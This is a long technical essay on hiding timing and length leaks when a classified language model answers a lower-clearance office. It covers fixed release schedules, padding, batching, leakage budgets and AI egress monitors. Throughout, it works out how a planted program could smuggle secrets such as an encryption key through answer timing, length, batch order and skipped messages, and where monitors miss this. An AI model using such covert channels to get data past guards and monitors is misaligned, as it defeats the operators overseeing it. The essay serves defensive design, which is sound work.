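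Noise is a poor defence for secrets that stay the same for years, such as an informant's identity or the existence of the Heron programme, because Low can average it out by asking repeatedly or by pooling answers from several offices. Hiding a cache hit from a customer who can send many requests at once already takes noise several times larger than the time saved.

A planted program makes the problem worse because it can choose the size of the timing difference. If the system lets answers take anywhere from 2 to 60 seconds, the program can create a difference of 58 seconds. A random exponential delay with a mean ten times as long would add an average of nearly ten minutes to each answer. At 30 answers per bit, the program could leak a 256-bit key through timing alone in about 38 working days, or sooner with a more efficient code. Random padding of streamed packets has the same weakness, since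 an eavesdropper can combine evidence from many packets.

When the difference in timing is large, hiding it with random delays also means longer waits than a fixed delay would. For the harbour answer, random delays averaging 280 seconds could still fail to hide the difference after 30 mornings. The office's answers never take more than 60 seconds to produce, so releasing each one exactly 60 seconds after its question would hide the difference completely, and the office would get its answers sooner.

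## Release on a fixed schedule, and batching

Releasing each answer 60 seconds after its question works because the Low office can predict the arrival time before the model has read anything. In general, an answer's timing and size reveal nothing new if Low could calculate both from the question, the time it was sent, the published schedule and the answers Low has already received. As with refusal rules, an engineer can test a design by asking whether a copy of the release software, running on the Low network without any High files, would predict every arrival correctly. Sun and Xiao's shared cache, in which a simulated scheduler sets the release times, is built to pass a similar test.

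To keep the length from an eavesdropper, the gateway also has to pad every answer to a size that doesn't depend on its content.

### Setting the deadline

The deadline has to be long enough for the slowest answer. *A Framework for Differential Privacy Against Timing Attacks* (2024) points out two drawbacks of making a program always take the same time. Fast runs have to last as long as the slowest possible run, and the program must either drop part of a large input or reveal an upper limit on its size.

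The operator of a High model faces the same choice. If High's file on the harbour grows from 40 pages to 400, the model may not be able to read it all within 60 seconds. The operator can limit how much the software fetches, which may leave out the report that matters, or extend the deadline, which suggests to Low that some High file has grown. Reviewing the deadline once a year, with a generous margin, reveals much less than changing it whenever the model can't finish in time.

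The same paper calls constant running time overkill for its goal, differential privacy, which requires only that adding or removing one record barely changes what an observer sees. That weaker standard might be enough to protect a secret contained in a single High report. But a crisis produces many reports at once, and the small changes the standard allows for each can add up to a large one.

### One message a minute

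A deadline hides how long the work took, but not how many messages crossed. On an encrypted link between two High sites, that number may be secret. Fixed-rate release hides the number from outsiders by having the gateway send a message of set size at set times, with a dummy message when nothing is ready.

Suppose the gateway sends the example office one 800-token message every minute. An eight-hour day has 480 slots, of which 200 carry answers and 280 carry dummies. Encryption makes the dummies indistinguishable from answers. If the gateway also runs at night, the day has 1,440 slots and 1,240 dummies. The day's messages then total about 4.6 megabytes, or 23 times the office's unpadded traffic, but the average rate is only 430 bits per second, far below what a dial-up modem can carry.

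This schedule protects against an eavesdropper but can worsen the leak to the recipient. Suppose the harbour question arrives 15 seconds before a slot. If the model takes two seconds, the answer goes out in that slot. If it takes 30 seconds, the answer goes out in the next one, a minute later. The office sees a difference of 60 seconds instead of 28, and it can time its questions to produce this result every morning.

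The gateway can prevent this by assigning each question, on arrival, the first free slot at least 60 seconds later. Only the office's own earlier questions occupy slots, so the office could work out the assignment itself. If High users shared the slots, their traffic would delay the office's answers and reveal how busy those users were.

The table compares different schedules, assuming the 200 questions arrive at random moments during the working day. The extra wait it lists is in addition to the 60 seconds allowed for the model.

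| Time between slots | Slots per working day | Dummies | Average extra wait | Data per working day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 240 | 40 | 6 minutes | 0.8 MB |
| 1 minute | 480 | 280 | 51 seconds | 1.5 MB |
| 30 seconds | 960 | 760 | 19 seconds | 3.1 MB |
| 10 seconds | 2,880 | 2,680 | 5 seconds | 9.2 MB |

With one slot a minute, a user waits just under two minutes on average, and longer if colleagues all ask at once. With a slot every ten seconds, the average wait is about 65 seconds. Dummy messages use few resources in an office that exchanges short texts, so the operator has little reason to limit them.

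The timetable also has to stay the same in a crisis. If the gateway normally stops at five o'clock but runs until midnight when High analysts are working late, an eavesdropper can tell which days are unusual without knowing which messages are real.

Dummies don't hide the number of real summaries from the intended recipient, who has to discard the dummies. An allied force that normally receives two real summaries a night will notice if it suddenly receives nine, however many dummies come with them. To hide the change from the recipient, High would have to send exactly two real summaries every night, holding some back on busy nights and sending them on quiet ones. The ninth summary would then arrive several days late, which may be unacceptable if it is a warning.

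### *IOValve*

*IOValve* (Lee, Drean and colleagues, 2025) describes a fixed-rate system built at Microsoft Research for large AI jobs. The system is designed for a customer who rents whole machines in a cloud data centre. The customer trusts the hardware and the building's physical security, but not the cloud provider's software or the software that processes the data, since either might contain a planted program.

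Each machine's only connection to the outside is a data processing unit, a network card with its own processor and memory. Data passes between two machines in three steps:

1. The sending card regularly checks a buffer in its machine's memory and copies any waiting data into its own memory.
2. At set intervals, the card encrypts a packet of set size and sends it to the receiving card. If it has no data, or the receiver has no room, it sends a dummy.
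3. The receiving card discards dummies and copies real data into its machine's memory.

The copying in the first step prevents a timing leak. An ordinary network card reads outgoing data straight from the machine's main memory, so a planted program can delay packets by keeping that memory busy. Lee and colleagues measured the round trip of a small message while a program did this. In the ordinary arrangement, the average rose from 6.06 to 8.75 microseconds. In their arrangement, where the cards used only their own memory, it rose from 7.04 to 7.09, too little to tell reliably whether the main memory was busy. Flooding the connection between the machine and its card added 20% to the round trip in the ordinary arrangement and less than 1% in theirs.

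The researchers ran these tests without the fixed schedule because its overhead would have hidden the effect they were looking for. The results are good evidence that the two shared parts of the hardware don't carry a signal, but the tests didn't include an attempt to get a message through the complete system.

The fixed schedule slowed real jobs only slightly. Fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model, took 2.1 to 4.1% longer for two Llama 3 models. A molecular simulation system took 3.4 to 5.1% longer to train and fine-tune. In batch inference, where a model answers many prompts together, throughput fell by 0.2 to 8.5% across batches of one to 50 prompts. The drop was 1.4% with batches of 20, the size that produced the most tokens per second.

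Large network transfers lost between a fifth and two-fifths of their speed, but this hardly affected the total time because the processors spent most of it computing. Faster processors would spend less time computing, so the network delay might affect the total more. The tests used only two machines, each with an older GPU, connected directly by one cable.

Lee and colleagues think the system is less suitable for chatbots, because the lengths of prompts and answers are hard to predict and large fixed packets would be mostly empty. They exclude physical attacks and attempts to corrupt or stop the work. A power meter outside the machine would still show when it was busy, and someone at the data centre could see how long the customer kept the machines running.

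The main limit of *IOValve* at a classified boundary is that it protects traffic only from outsiders. It encrypts data for machines that the customer trusts, and those machines can read it. This protection suits a link between two High sites, or a High model running on leased machines. In the query arrangement, the Low office is the intended recipient and has the key, so the gateway also needs fixed deadlines and the guard still has to check every answer.

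### Why web browsing costs more to hide

Researchers have tried for years to use fixed-rate traffic to stop eavesdroppers from recognising websites by their encrypted packet patterns. Liu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic*, review two well-known designs. BuFLO, from 2012, sends packets of one length at a fixed rate for at least a minimum time. Tamaraw, from 2014, uses separate fixed rates for uploads and downloads and rounds the amount of traffic up to a whole number of blocks. Tamaraw has a provable upper limit on how often an attacker can identify a site.

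According to the review, BuFLO adds more than 100% to the traffic. On the real Tor network, which hides who is visiting which site, Tamaraw added 135% to the traffic and increased delays by 78%. Defences that disguise the pattern without fixing the rate add less overhead, but recent attacks on them identified more than 90% of sites.

Web pages arrive in short bursts separated by long silences, which is the worst case for a fixed rate. A slow rate delays each page, while a fast one fills the silences with dummy traffic. Streamed answers follow much the same pattern. At 0.074 seconds per token, a 250-token answer streams for 18.5 seconds. If an analyst asks ten questions an hour, real tokens flow for about three minutes of each hour, and a link that sends constantly at that rate would carry more than 18 dummy tokens for every real one.

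Sharing the link reduces the waste. Twenty such analysts would on average have one answer streaming at any moment, so a link with room for four answers at once would rarely be full and would carry about three dummy tokens for each real one. If five analysts needed it at once, their answers would slow down, but only people on High would notice.

An overnight job that summarises 50,000 documents needs very few dummy packets, because there is always something to send. Nobody is waiting for the next word, so the gateway can store results until the next packet has room. The same basic technique therefore adds a few per cent to the traffic of a batch job but more than doubles that of a web browser.

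### Do efficient systems have to leak?

Liu and colleagues go further and claim to prove that any efficient system carrying distinguishable kinds of traffic must leak. Their theorem compares two activities, such as visiting two websites, and sets a lower limit on what an observer learns. If the two are equally likely, the limit is

I ≥ (1 / (2 ln 2)) × (ρ × (Δ − 2LC) / 2)²

Here Δ is how much the two activities differ on some measure before encryption and transmission. C is an upper limit on how far the system changes the traffic on average, and L is how strongly such changes can affect the measure. The last factor, ρ, is the share of the difference that the observer can still detect.

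The theorem holds only if C is less than Δ/2L, which assumes that the system changes the traffic too little to remove the difference. For the harbour answer, the measure is the wait, so Δ is 28 seconds, L is 1, and the gateway must change waits by less than 14 seconds on average. Releasing every answer after 60 seconds delays the fast one by 58 seconds and the slow one by 30, so the theorem doesn't apply and the wait reveals nothing.

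Liu and colleagues argue that real systems must satisfy the condition because users won't accept unlimited delay or traffic. But even with delay capped at 60 seconds, a system has more than enough room to hide a 28-second difference. They include the condition in their formal statement of the general result but omit it from their summary, where they say that leakage is inevitable whenever two applications differ. If "efficient" means that the system barely alters its traffic, the summary is true almost by definition.

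They also say that forcing every application to send at one constant rate would destroy the applications. That is plausible for a network that carries voice calls and films as well as web pages, since they cite delay limits of 150 to 200 milliseconds for calls and browsing. The example office is a counterexample because it exchanges only short texts and already waits up to a minute. *IOValve* is another, at least for network traffic, because it sends at a constant rate and loses only a few per cent on the jobs it was designed for.

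An operator who insists on quick answers and little extra traffic will probably still have to accept some leakage. Liu and colleagues also show that when a small difference remains, an observer's error rate falls exponentially with the number of independent observations.

### The missed slot

The condition fails as soon as an answer misses its slot. Suppose one answer in 1,000 takes longer than 60 seconds on ordinary days, so the office sees a late answer about once a week. Averaged over the year, these misses can carry only about 0.01 bits per answer. But if a crisis overloads the High engine and 5% of answers are late, the office sees about ten late answers in one day, so the schedule fails when High most needs it.

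The best remedy is to make missed deadlines independent of what High is doing, which is another reason to reserve an engine for Low's questions. The software can also limit both the documents the model reads and the tokens it writes, including hidden reasoning, so that the longest possible job fits the deadline. But cutting work short can reduce accuracy. *Tail Victims in Termination Timing Channel Defenses beyond Cryptographic Kernels*, by Wei, Harris and colleagues, reports that a database system that stopped queries at a time limit lost some accuracy and still had an overhead of 2.5 to 6 times.

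If an answer isn't ready by its assigned slot, the gateway should send "No answer can be released" in that slot, as it would for a refusal. An eavesdropper sees an ordinary message, and the office can't tell a slow answer from a forbidden one. Sending the real answer later would undo this, so the gateway should discard it and leave the office to ask again.

The gateway can also be slightly late when the machine it runs on is busy. *An Evaluation of Bucketing in Systems with Non-Deterministic Timing Behavior* tested a defence that releases results only at a few permitted times. On real systems, those times were imprecise, which made the defence less effective, but it still reduced the leak significantly. Millisecond differences hardly matter for an accidental leak across a busy network, but a planted program could use them to leak data gradually over many answers. A separate processor for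 releases, like the network card in *IOValve*, helps to prevent this. Cock, Ge and colleagues spent 2,000 hours observing timing channels on seL4, an operating system kernel with a mathematical proof of correctness. They argued that such channels were still beyond formal analysis, so engineers had to measure them.

### Predictive mitigation

Setting a fixed deadline requires knowing the maximum time a result can take. Askarov, Zhang and Myers (2010), in *Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels*, proposed a method that can work without a known maximum. A mitigator predicts when each result will be ready and holds it until then. Whenever a result isn't ready by its predicted time, the mitigator spaces its later predictions further apart.

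In a simple version, the mitigator releases one result every q seconds. If nothing is ready at a scheduled time, it doubles the interval to 2q, and after the next failure to 4q. An observer who knows the rule can predict every release except for the failures, so counting the possible patterns of failures gives a limit on the leak:

1. The first failure takes at least q seconds, the second at least another 2q, and so on. N failures therefore take at least (2ᴺ − 1) × q seconds.
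2. In a total time T, there can be at most log₂(T/q + 1) failures.
3. Each failure happens at one of at most T/q scheduled times or doesn't happen, which gives at most T/q + 1 possibilities.
4. Multiplying the possibilities for all the failures and taking the logarithm gives a limit of (log₂(T/q + 1))² bits.

A year of 250 eight-hour days has 120,000 minutes. With an initial interval of one minute, message timing can carry at most about 285 bits over that year. If a planted program could freely decide each minute whether a message went out, it could send 120,000 bits.

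Releases at regular intervals suit a steady feed better than questions and answers. *Predictive mitigation of timing channels in interactive systems* (Zhang, Askarov and Myers, 2011) therefore allowed predictions to depend on any public information. For the office, this could include a question's arrival time and length. The principle is the same as the condition for a closed channel, except that a prediction may occasionally fail and leak a little.

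Suppose the gateway starts with a prediction of two seconds per answer and doubles it whenever an answer isn't ready in time. It doubles the prediction at most five times, because 64 seconds is long enough for every answer. Each doubling occurs at one of the year's 50,000 answers or not at all, so the timing can carry at most 5 × log₂(50,001) ≈ 78 bits a year. Without the mitigator, the limit is about 294,000 bits.

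However, a few slow answers make all later ones slow. If the gateway resets to two seconds every Monday, users get some quick answers each week, but the limit on the leak rises to about 2,500 bits a year. If an office knows that no answer takes more than a minute, it would do better with a fixed 60-second deadline, which is slightly faster than 64 seconds and leaks nothing.

A system that leaks little in total can still leak a lot about particular secrets. Wei and colleagues applied predictive mitigation to a web browser, a database and programs that analyse networks, then tried to identify each program's secret input from its running time. In the browser test, which used 200 websites, the correct site was among the attacker's first three guesses only 10.7% of the time on average. But for nearly 9% of the sites, the attacker's first three guesses included the correct one more than 90% of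 the time. On average across all the programs, 2.5% of inputs remained this exposed.

The exposed inputs tended to be near a point where the prediction doubles. For example, if an answer takes 15 seconds without a new High report and 17 seconds with one, a gateway predicting 16 seconds releases the first after 16 seconds and the second after 32. The mitigator has increased a two-second difference to 16 seconds. An operator can't easily tell in advance which secrets will be near such a point.

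### A few permitted times

Köpf and Dürmuth proposed a simpler compromise in 2009. Their method sorts running times into a few classes, much like size classes for length, and holds each result until the longest time in its class. If the gateway releases answers after either 10 or 60 seconds, each wait reveals at most one bit, so 200 answers a day reveal at most 200 bits. Users get quick answers when the model finishes early, but the harbour answer would still move from 10 seconds to 60 when new reports arrived.

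Köpf and Dürmuth designed the method for encryption software, where it protects much better because the software also uses a technique called blinding. The software combines each message with a fresh random number before decrypting it, then removes the effect of that number afterwards. An attacker who sends a message therefore doesn't know which value the software processed.

With blinding, the attacker learns nothing from the order of fast and slow results, only from the number of each. If there are two timing classes, the number of slow results in n attempts can take n + 1 values, so all n timings together reveal at most log₂(n + 1) bits about the key, or 15.6 bits for 50,000 attempts. *Vulnerability bounds and leakage resilience of blinded cryptography under timing attacks* (Köpf and Smith, 2010) proves tighter limits and shows that public-key encryption can remain secure under timing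 attacks if it combines blinding with such timing classes.

A language model has no equivalent of blinding, because the software can't replace a question about the harbour with a random one and then convert the answer back. The Low office knows which question produced each wait, so the limit for two classes is one bit per answer, or up to 50,000 bits a year.

### Releasing answers in batches

Batching whole answers means holding them and releasing several together. If the gateway sends the office a batch at a fixed time every hour, the office no longer sees when each answer was finished. Human reviewers can also spend up to an hour on a difficult answer without causing a visible delay. With 200 answers in an eight-hour day, an average batch contains 25.

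The rule for releasing the batch can still leak information. If the gateway waits until ten answers are ready, the release time depends on how fast High produced the tenth. If it sends all ready answers on the hour, the office can ask about the harbour 15 seconds before ten o'clock and see whether the answer is in the ten o'clock batch. A planted program that could move any answer to the next batch would send one bit per answer.

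An answer's batch should therefore depend only on when its question arrived. For example, every question received between eight and nine gets its answer at ten. The office can then predict which answers each batch will contain, and the model has at least an hour to write each one. Users wait an hour and a half on average, though, and those who need to ask follow-up questions get only about four rounds in a working day.

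If the answers in a batch appear in the order in which the model finished them, the office can also see which took longest. Twenty-five answers have 25! possible orders, so a planted program could use the order to send about 84 bits per batch, or a 256-bit key in four batches. Sorting the answers by question number removes this channel completely. Shuffling them would also work if the gateway chose the order at random, but an auditor can check a sorted list more easily.

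An eavesdropper who can't read a batch may still learn from its size. Suppose the gateway encrypts 25 answers as one message without padding, and each answer's length varies independently with a standard deviation of 200 tokens. The total length then has a standard deviation of 1,000 tokens. If new reports lengthen the harbour answer by 40 tokens, the variation in the other answers makes the change hard to detect. An eavesdropper would need about 6,800 batches to detect it with 5% false positives and 5% false negatives, or 27 years at one harbour question per working day. But when the harbour question is the only one in the batch, no other answers hide its length, so the gateway should pad every batch to the same size.

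Batches can also hide who is communicating with whom. In 1981 David Chaum proposed mix networks, in which relays collect messages from many people and send them on together so that an observer can't match senders with recipients. The number of messages in a batch is a poor measure of this protection. Liu and colleagues cite work showing that ten equally likely candidates hide someone better than 100 candidates of whom one is 90% likely.

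The protection also weakens over time if people have regular habits. Suppose a High desk always writes to the same one of 100 allied offices, and each batch goes to that office and nine others chosen at random. An eavesdropper who knows when the desk is writing has ten candidates after the first batch. Each wrong candidate has a 1 in 11 chance of also receiving the next batch, so after three batches the right office is usually the only one left. Sending every batch to all 100 offices, with dummy messages for the other 90, would remove the pattern.

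## Leakage budgets and approval at a boundary

A fixed schedule hides when an answer was ready, but the answer's length, a refusal or a log entry can still reveal something about High. An operator therefore has to combine several remedies, and somebody has to decide whether to accept the remaining leaks.

### A strict design

Suppose the Low office asks about the harbour at 15 seconds past nine. In a strict design, the question goes through six steps:

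1. The gateway compares the question with a published list of closed topics before any software searches a High file. If the topic is closed, the reply will be "No answer can be released."
2. The gateway books the first free one-minute slot at least 60 seconds away, which is 9:02.
3. An engine that handles only Low's questions writes the answer, within limits on how much it may read and write.
4. The guard checks the answer. If the guard blocks it, or if it isn't ready in time, the gateway substitutes the same notice as for a closed topic.
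5. The gateway pads the message to 800 tokens, encrypts it and sends it at 9:02.
6. The full record of the request stays on High.

The office gets its reply at 9:02 whether the model needed two seconds or 30.

Suppose, as before, that 30 of the day's 200 questions fall under closed topics and are refused. Those refusals depend only on the questions, so they reveal nothing about High. The other 170 questions reach the model, and their replies can still leak information about High.

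An outsider watching the encrypted link learns nothing from the size or timing of these replies, but the Low office can see which of its questions got the notice. If the system is not deliberately leaking and 1% of the 170 daily questions end in a block or a missed deadline, the notices reveal at most 14 bits a day. Without deliberate leaking, the length of an answer gives the office no information beyond the text itself.

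A planted program can leak much more, because padding doesn't hide an answer's length from the office. The program can still send 9.6 bits per answer, or about 1,630 bits a day. Sending a 256-bit key would take 27 answers, compared with 17 if the operator had done nothing. The strict design protects well against outsiders and accidents, but does little against a planted program whose accomplice can read the answers.

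The average wait is just under two minutes. If the gateway released each answer immediately, an average answer of 250 tokens would take about 19 seconds, so the design adds roughly five hours of waiting a day across the office. Traffic grows nearly eightfold, to 1.5 megabytes per working day. Much of this traffic is dummy messages, which the operator may not need. Every question gets exactly one reply, so the dummies hide only how many questions the office asks, and only if the office also sends its questions at a fixed rate.

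The engine is probably the largest expense. It takes less than an hour to write 170 average answers, so it would be idle for most of the day.

These figures assume that software alone checks the answers. But the GCSB wants a person from a strictly limited list to authorise each release. Reading 170 answers of about 190 words each would take nearly three hours a day, and a 60-second deadline would leave no time for this review. Hourly batches would give the reviewer enough time but raise the average wait to an hour and a half.

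### A looser design

An operator who wants faster answers could allow four sizes (100, 200, 400 and 800 tokens) and four release times (10, 20, 40 and 60 seconds after the question). The gateway would not use dummies, and would send every notice in the smallest size after 60 seconds.

An outsider could then see 16 combinations of size and time, which carry at most four bits per answer. The office would see either the notice or the exact length and one of four release times, which makes 3,125 possibilities, or 11.6 bits.

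When a system is not deliberately leaking information, an answer's release time usually follows from its length, so only the exceptions add information. Suppose 2% of answers go out later than their length would suggest, as the harbour answer would when new reports arrived. Those delays could carry up to 29 bits a day, in addition to the 14 from the notices.

| | Strict design | Looser design |
|---|---|---|
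| Most an outsider could learn, bits per day | 0 | 680 |
| Most an innocent system could reveal to the office, bits per day | 14 | 43 |
| Most a planted program could send to the office, bits per day | 1,630 | 1,970 |
| Average wait | 111 seconds | about 30 seconds |
| Traffic compared with no padding | 7.7 | about 1.4 |

The strict design is worth the extra 80 seconds or so per question if the operator mainly fears an eavesdropper. The choice between the two designs hardly matters if the operator is more worried about a planted program with an accomplice in the office, because most of the capacity is in the length of the answers. In that case it would be better to restrict the model to a few fixed replies. With four, such as "yes", "no", "no information" and the notice, each reply carries at most two bits, including the information in its words, or 340 bits a day over 170 questions.

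### Charging each answer to a budget

A leakage budget limits how many bits a service's answers may leak over a given period. The operator sets the period and the limit, counts each answer as leaking the most it could, and stops or slows the service when the total reaches the limit.

Suppose High changes a 256-bit encryption key every 20 working days. The owner will tolerate losing 128 bits in that time, because the remaining 128 would still be far too many to guess. That would allow the office 13 prose answers from the strict design, at 9.6 bits each, or 64 answers chosen from four fixed replies, at 2 bits each. The office normally asks 4,000 questions in those 20 days, so a budget that reliably protected the key from a planted program would leave it with almost no service.

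Changing the key more often would help. If High changed it every day, the office could have 13 prose answers or 64 fixed replies a day under the same limit. The budget is also much easier to meet if it covers only leakage to outsiders. The strict design's answers then use none of it, although each answer from the looser design still uses four bits.

Every answer must use the same amount of the leakage budget, whatever the model found. If the operator deducted from the budget only for unusual answers, the time at which the service stopped would reveal how many there had been. With a fixed deduction, the office can work out from its own questions when the budget will run out. The operator can still count unusual delays and refusals on High and review them once a month, as long as the count doesn't automatically change the service.

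All the offices that use the model should share one budget. Otherwise, accomplices in three offices could each collect 128 bits and combine them to recover the whole key.

A leakage budget can't protect a one-bit secret, such as whether a certain person is an informant, because even a slow channel can leak one bit. The budget also covers only the observables that the operator has thought of. If the leakage counted for each answer leaves out what the token count on the supplier's invoice reveals, the real total may be above the limit while the ledger shows it well below.

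### Two proposals for AI agents

Metere (2026), in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, describes software that keeps a similar ledger. It checks an AI agent's outgoing messages, on the assumption that an attacker has already induced the agent to leak data. Each destination has a "leaky bucket", an allowance of bits that refills at a set rate. A scanner estimates how much hidden data a message could contain, and the monitor subtracts this from the allowance. When the allowance runs out, the monitor delays or cancels further suspicious messages.

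Metere's scanner deliberately overestimates leakage, so harmless content such as a random identifier can use up part of the allowance. The paper describes deductions for suspicious content, but none for a message's timing or length. If each destination had a separate allowance, accomplices in several Low offices could combine theirs.

The monitor controls timing separately. In Metere's test, an attacker signalled through the gaps between messages. Rounding the sending times to a grid left about a fifth of the channel open. Releasing messages at a fixed pace reduced the measured leak to zero over 20 trials.

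That result depends on the attacker sending quickly. The fixed pace sets only a minimum gap between messages, so a program could presumably still create a longer gap by sending nothing for a while. At one message a minute, it could signal up to 480 bits in a working day by choosing which minutes to skip. The monitor can fill such gaps with dummy traffic, but doesn't by default. Metere acknowledges that an agent can always leak one bit by choosing whether to send a message. In the strict design, a planted program can't leave a gap, because the gateway sends something in every slot.

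Metere lists message size as a channel but gives no measured result for it. In an optional step, a second model rephrases each message, which might change a length set by a planted program, but Metere left this step out of the benchmark. The paper's only author works for Enclawed, a company in this business, so the results need an independent test before anyone relies on them at a classified boundary.

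Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the Chinese technology company Tencent, make a more modest claim in *AgenticOS*. They propose an operating system on which an AI agent must declare in advance what it needs to do, and a gateway carries out only the actions that the declaration covers. They accept that such a system can't eliminate covert channels, because an agent could still signal through the timing of its requests, the length of its output, whether it makes a request at all, or which of several acceptable summaries it writes.

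To reduce these leaks, Zhao and colleagues suggest handling requests in fixed time windows, sending output in fixed-size blocks, and limiting how much an agent can send. Fixed-size blocks don't fully hide an answer's length, because an observer can count them. With blocks of 100 tokens, each of the office's answers would fill between one and eight blocks, so the number of blocks could carry three bits.

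For highly sensitive work, they also suggest making the output follow a template. This is their most useful suggestion against a planted program because it limits the choice of words as well as the length.

They report no measurements. They aim to reduce the remaining leaks to a level that is "difficult to exploit in practice", but they don't say how many bits that would be, and an official asked to approve such a system would need a figure.

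### Official requirements

Control SC-31 in NIST SP 800-53, the US government's main catalogue of security controls, covers covert channels. According to the text reproduced in CSF Tools' *SC-31*, an organisation that adopts the control must identify communications that could serve as covert channels and estimate their maximum bandwidth. Three optional additions call for testing some of the channels to see whether anyone could exploit them, reducing their bandwidth to a limit, and measuring their bandwidth in actual operation.

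The guidance accompanying SC-31 describes this analysis as useful for cross-domain systems, but SC-31 isn't in any of the catalogue's standard sets of controls, even the one for high-impact systems. It also lets each organisation choose its own limit, whereas the 1985 guidance gave figures. myctrl.tools' *SC-31(2) Maximum Bandwidth* reproduces a warning that organisations usually can't eliminate covert channels, especially timing channels, without a significant loss of performance.

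SC-31's guidance says developers are best placed to find the channels. Finding them is harder with a language model, because the supplier may build the engine while the operator writes the search software, and the High files determine how much work each question takes. Neither the supplier nor the operator alone can predict how long an answer will take, so measurements on the working system matter more.

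The operator could write false reports about an invented harbour and ask the system the same question with and without those reports on High. If the answer met its deadline in all 300 trials with the reports, the true rate of missed deadlines would probably be below 1%. This would be good evidence about accidental leaks but little evidence about a planted program, which could behave normally during the test.

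Classified US systems must also meet the minimum controls in *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2022), from the US Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS). These controls are based on the assumption that insider threats exist and that skilled attackers may already be inside. This supports counting what a planted program could send as well as what a system leaks unintentionally. The minimum controls don't cover communication between security domains, for which the committee refers operators to a separate supplement, the Cross Domain Solutions Overlay. CSIAC (2024), a US defence information centre, dates the overlay to February 2023.

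The committee's catalogue also contains controls for concealing or randomising communications and for giving a sender no feedback when a message fails validation. These closely resemble padding and the uniform notice, but neither is in the minimum sets.

The Australian and New Zealand guidance sets general rules for cross-domain solutions. The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises operators to limit the number of data types, because complex data is harder to check. It also says that accepting the risk of one cross-domain solution doesn't mean accepting the risk of another, and that a new use needs a fresh assessment. A guard approved for formatted ship reports would need a new assessment before it carried answers from a language model. In New Zealand, agencies that design a cross-domain solution for a Secret network must consult the GCSB and follow its directions. They must also log everything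 that leaves a highly classified network. For further guidance, the GCSB refers readers to the British principles, which also cover audit.

None of this guidance appears to address AI inference, the process of running a model to produce answers. Neither SC-31 nor the GCSB's section on cross-domain solutions mentions AI. Much of the guidance was also written before today's language models arrived on classified networks. Newer or classified rules may cover the subject.

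### Who accepts the remaining risk

The US Department of Defense's *Cross Domain (CD) Policy* (2015) requires at least two levels of approval for a cross-domain solution. An authorising official must approve the system for operation, and a department-wide committee, acting as "risk executive", must approve its use between the particular domains involved. The committee weighs the operational need for each flow of information against the risk to all the systems affected and to the department as a whole. The office that wants the answers therefore can't accept the risk on everyone else's behalf.

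The policy requires projects to choose from a list of approved cross-domain products where one meets the need, and to prefer an existing service. If nothing on the list is suitable, the project must compare the alternatives before choosing a modified product or new technology. Anyone who finds a system running outside its approved security configuration must report it immediately, so that commanders can decide whether to disconnect it. If the approved configuration includes the release timetable, an engineer can't shorten the deadline without approval because users complain about the wait.

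For the example office, the people approving the design should see separate leakage figures for outsiders, accidents and planted programs. A claim that the strict design leaks at most 14 bits a day would be correct for an innocent system but misleading if it omitted the 1,630 bits available to a planted program. The approvers also need to know which secrets the model can reach and how long each must stay secret. The daily allowance may be larger for an encryption key that changes tomorrow than for an informant's name.

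### Other ways to serve the office

The safest way to answer many of the questions is to give the office its own model on the Low network. If that model has never been trained on High data, can't read High files and shares no equipment with High, its answers can't reveal High's secrets. It can also stream its answers without a guard or a deadline. It can't answer questions that need information from High, but some may need only a good search of the office's own files. If the Low model could handle 150 of the 200 questions, a planted program on High could leak at most about 480 bits a day through the other 50.

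The office has to decide for itself which questions to send up. If High software decided, for example by sending back a message whenever it had something to add, its decisions would reveal what information High held.

Alternatively, High analysts could use the model themselves and release finished reports. The Low office then couldn't choose questions or time the model's work. This arrangement fits the GCSB's rule on human approval and leaves far fewer messages to control. If High released two reports a day and a planted program could set each one to any of 2,000 lengths, the lengths would carry at most 22 bits a day.

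This takes more staff time, and the office can't ask a quick follow-up question. The human reviewer may also miss hidden signals in the text. The Australian Cyber Security Centre says people are unreliable at finding hidden content without technical help, and get worse as the material becomes longer or more frequent. A reviewer with two reports to read has a better chance of finding them than one with 170 answers, but should still compare each report with its sources and not just look for forbidden words. High would also have to keep to a fixed number of reports, even in a crisis.

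High could also clear one or two people in the office to use a High terminal. They could question the model freely, and the timing of its answers wouldn't matter because they would be allowed to know any secrets it revealed. They would still need approval before passing anything on to their colleagues. This would suit an office with a few important questions better than one with 200 routine ones.

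The last option is to give Low no service at all. This removes the answer path and the need to measure and approve it, though outsiders who can observe the hardware or the invoice may still learn something. Withholding service could do serious harm if High holds information that a harbour is mined and nobody tells the office before it sends a ship. Users may also find less secure routes. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that moving files on removable media still connects the two domains, often without the filtering and detailed audit that a cross-domain solution provides.

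The operator can make a different choice for each secret. For most offices, a Low model for routine questions and released reports for the rest would be easier to justify than letting users question a High model directly. Where a direct service is necessary, the operator can give the engine that answers Low only selected High files. If neither the engine nor its search software can reach the informant files, and nobody working on those files shares its equipment, the timing and length of its answers can't depend on who the informants are.
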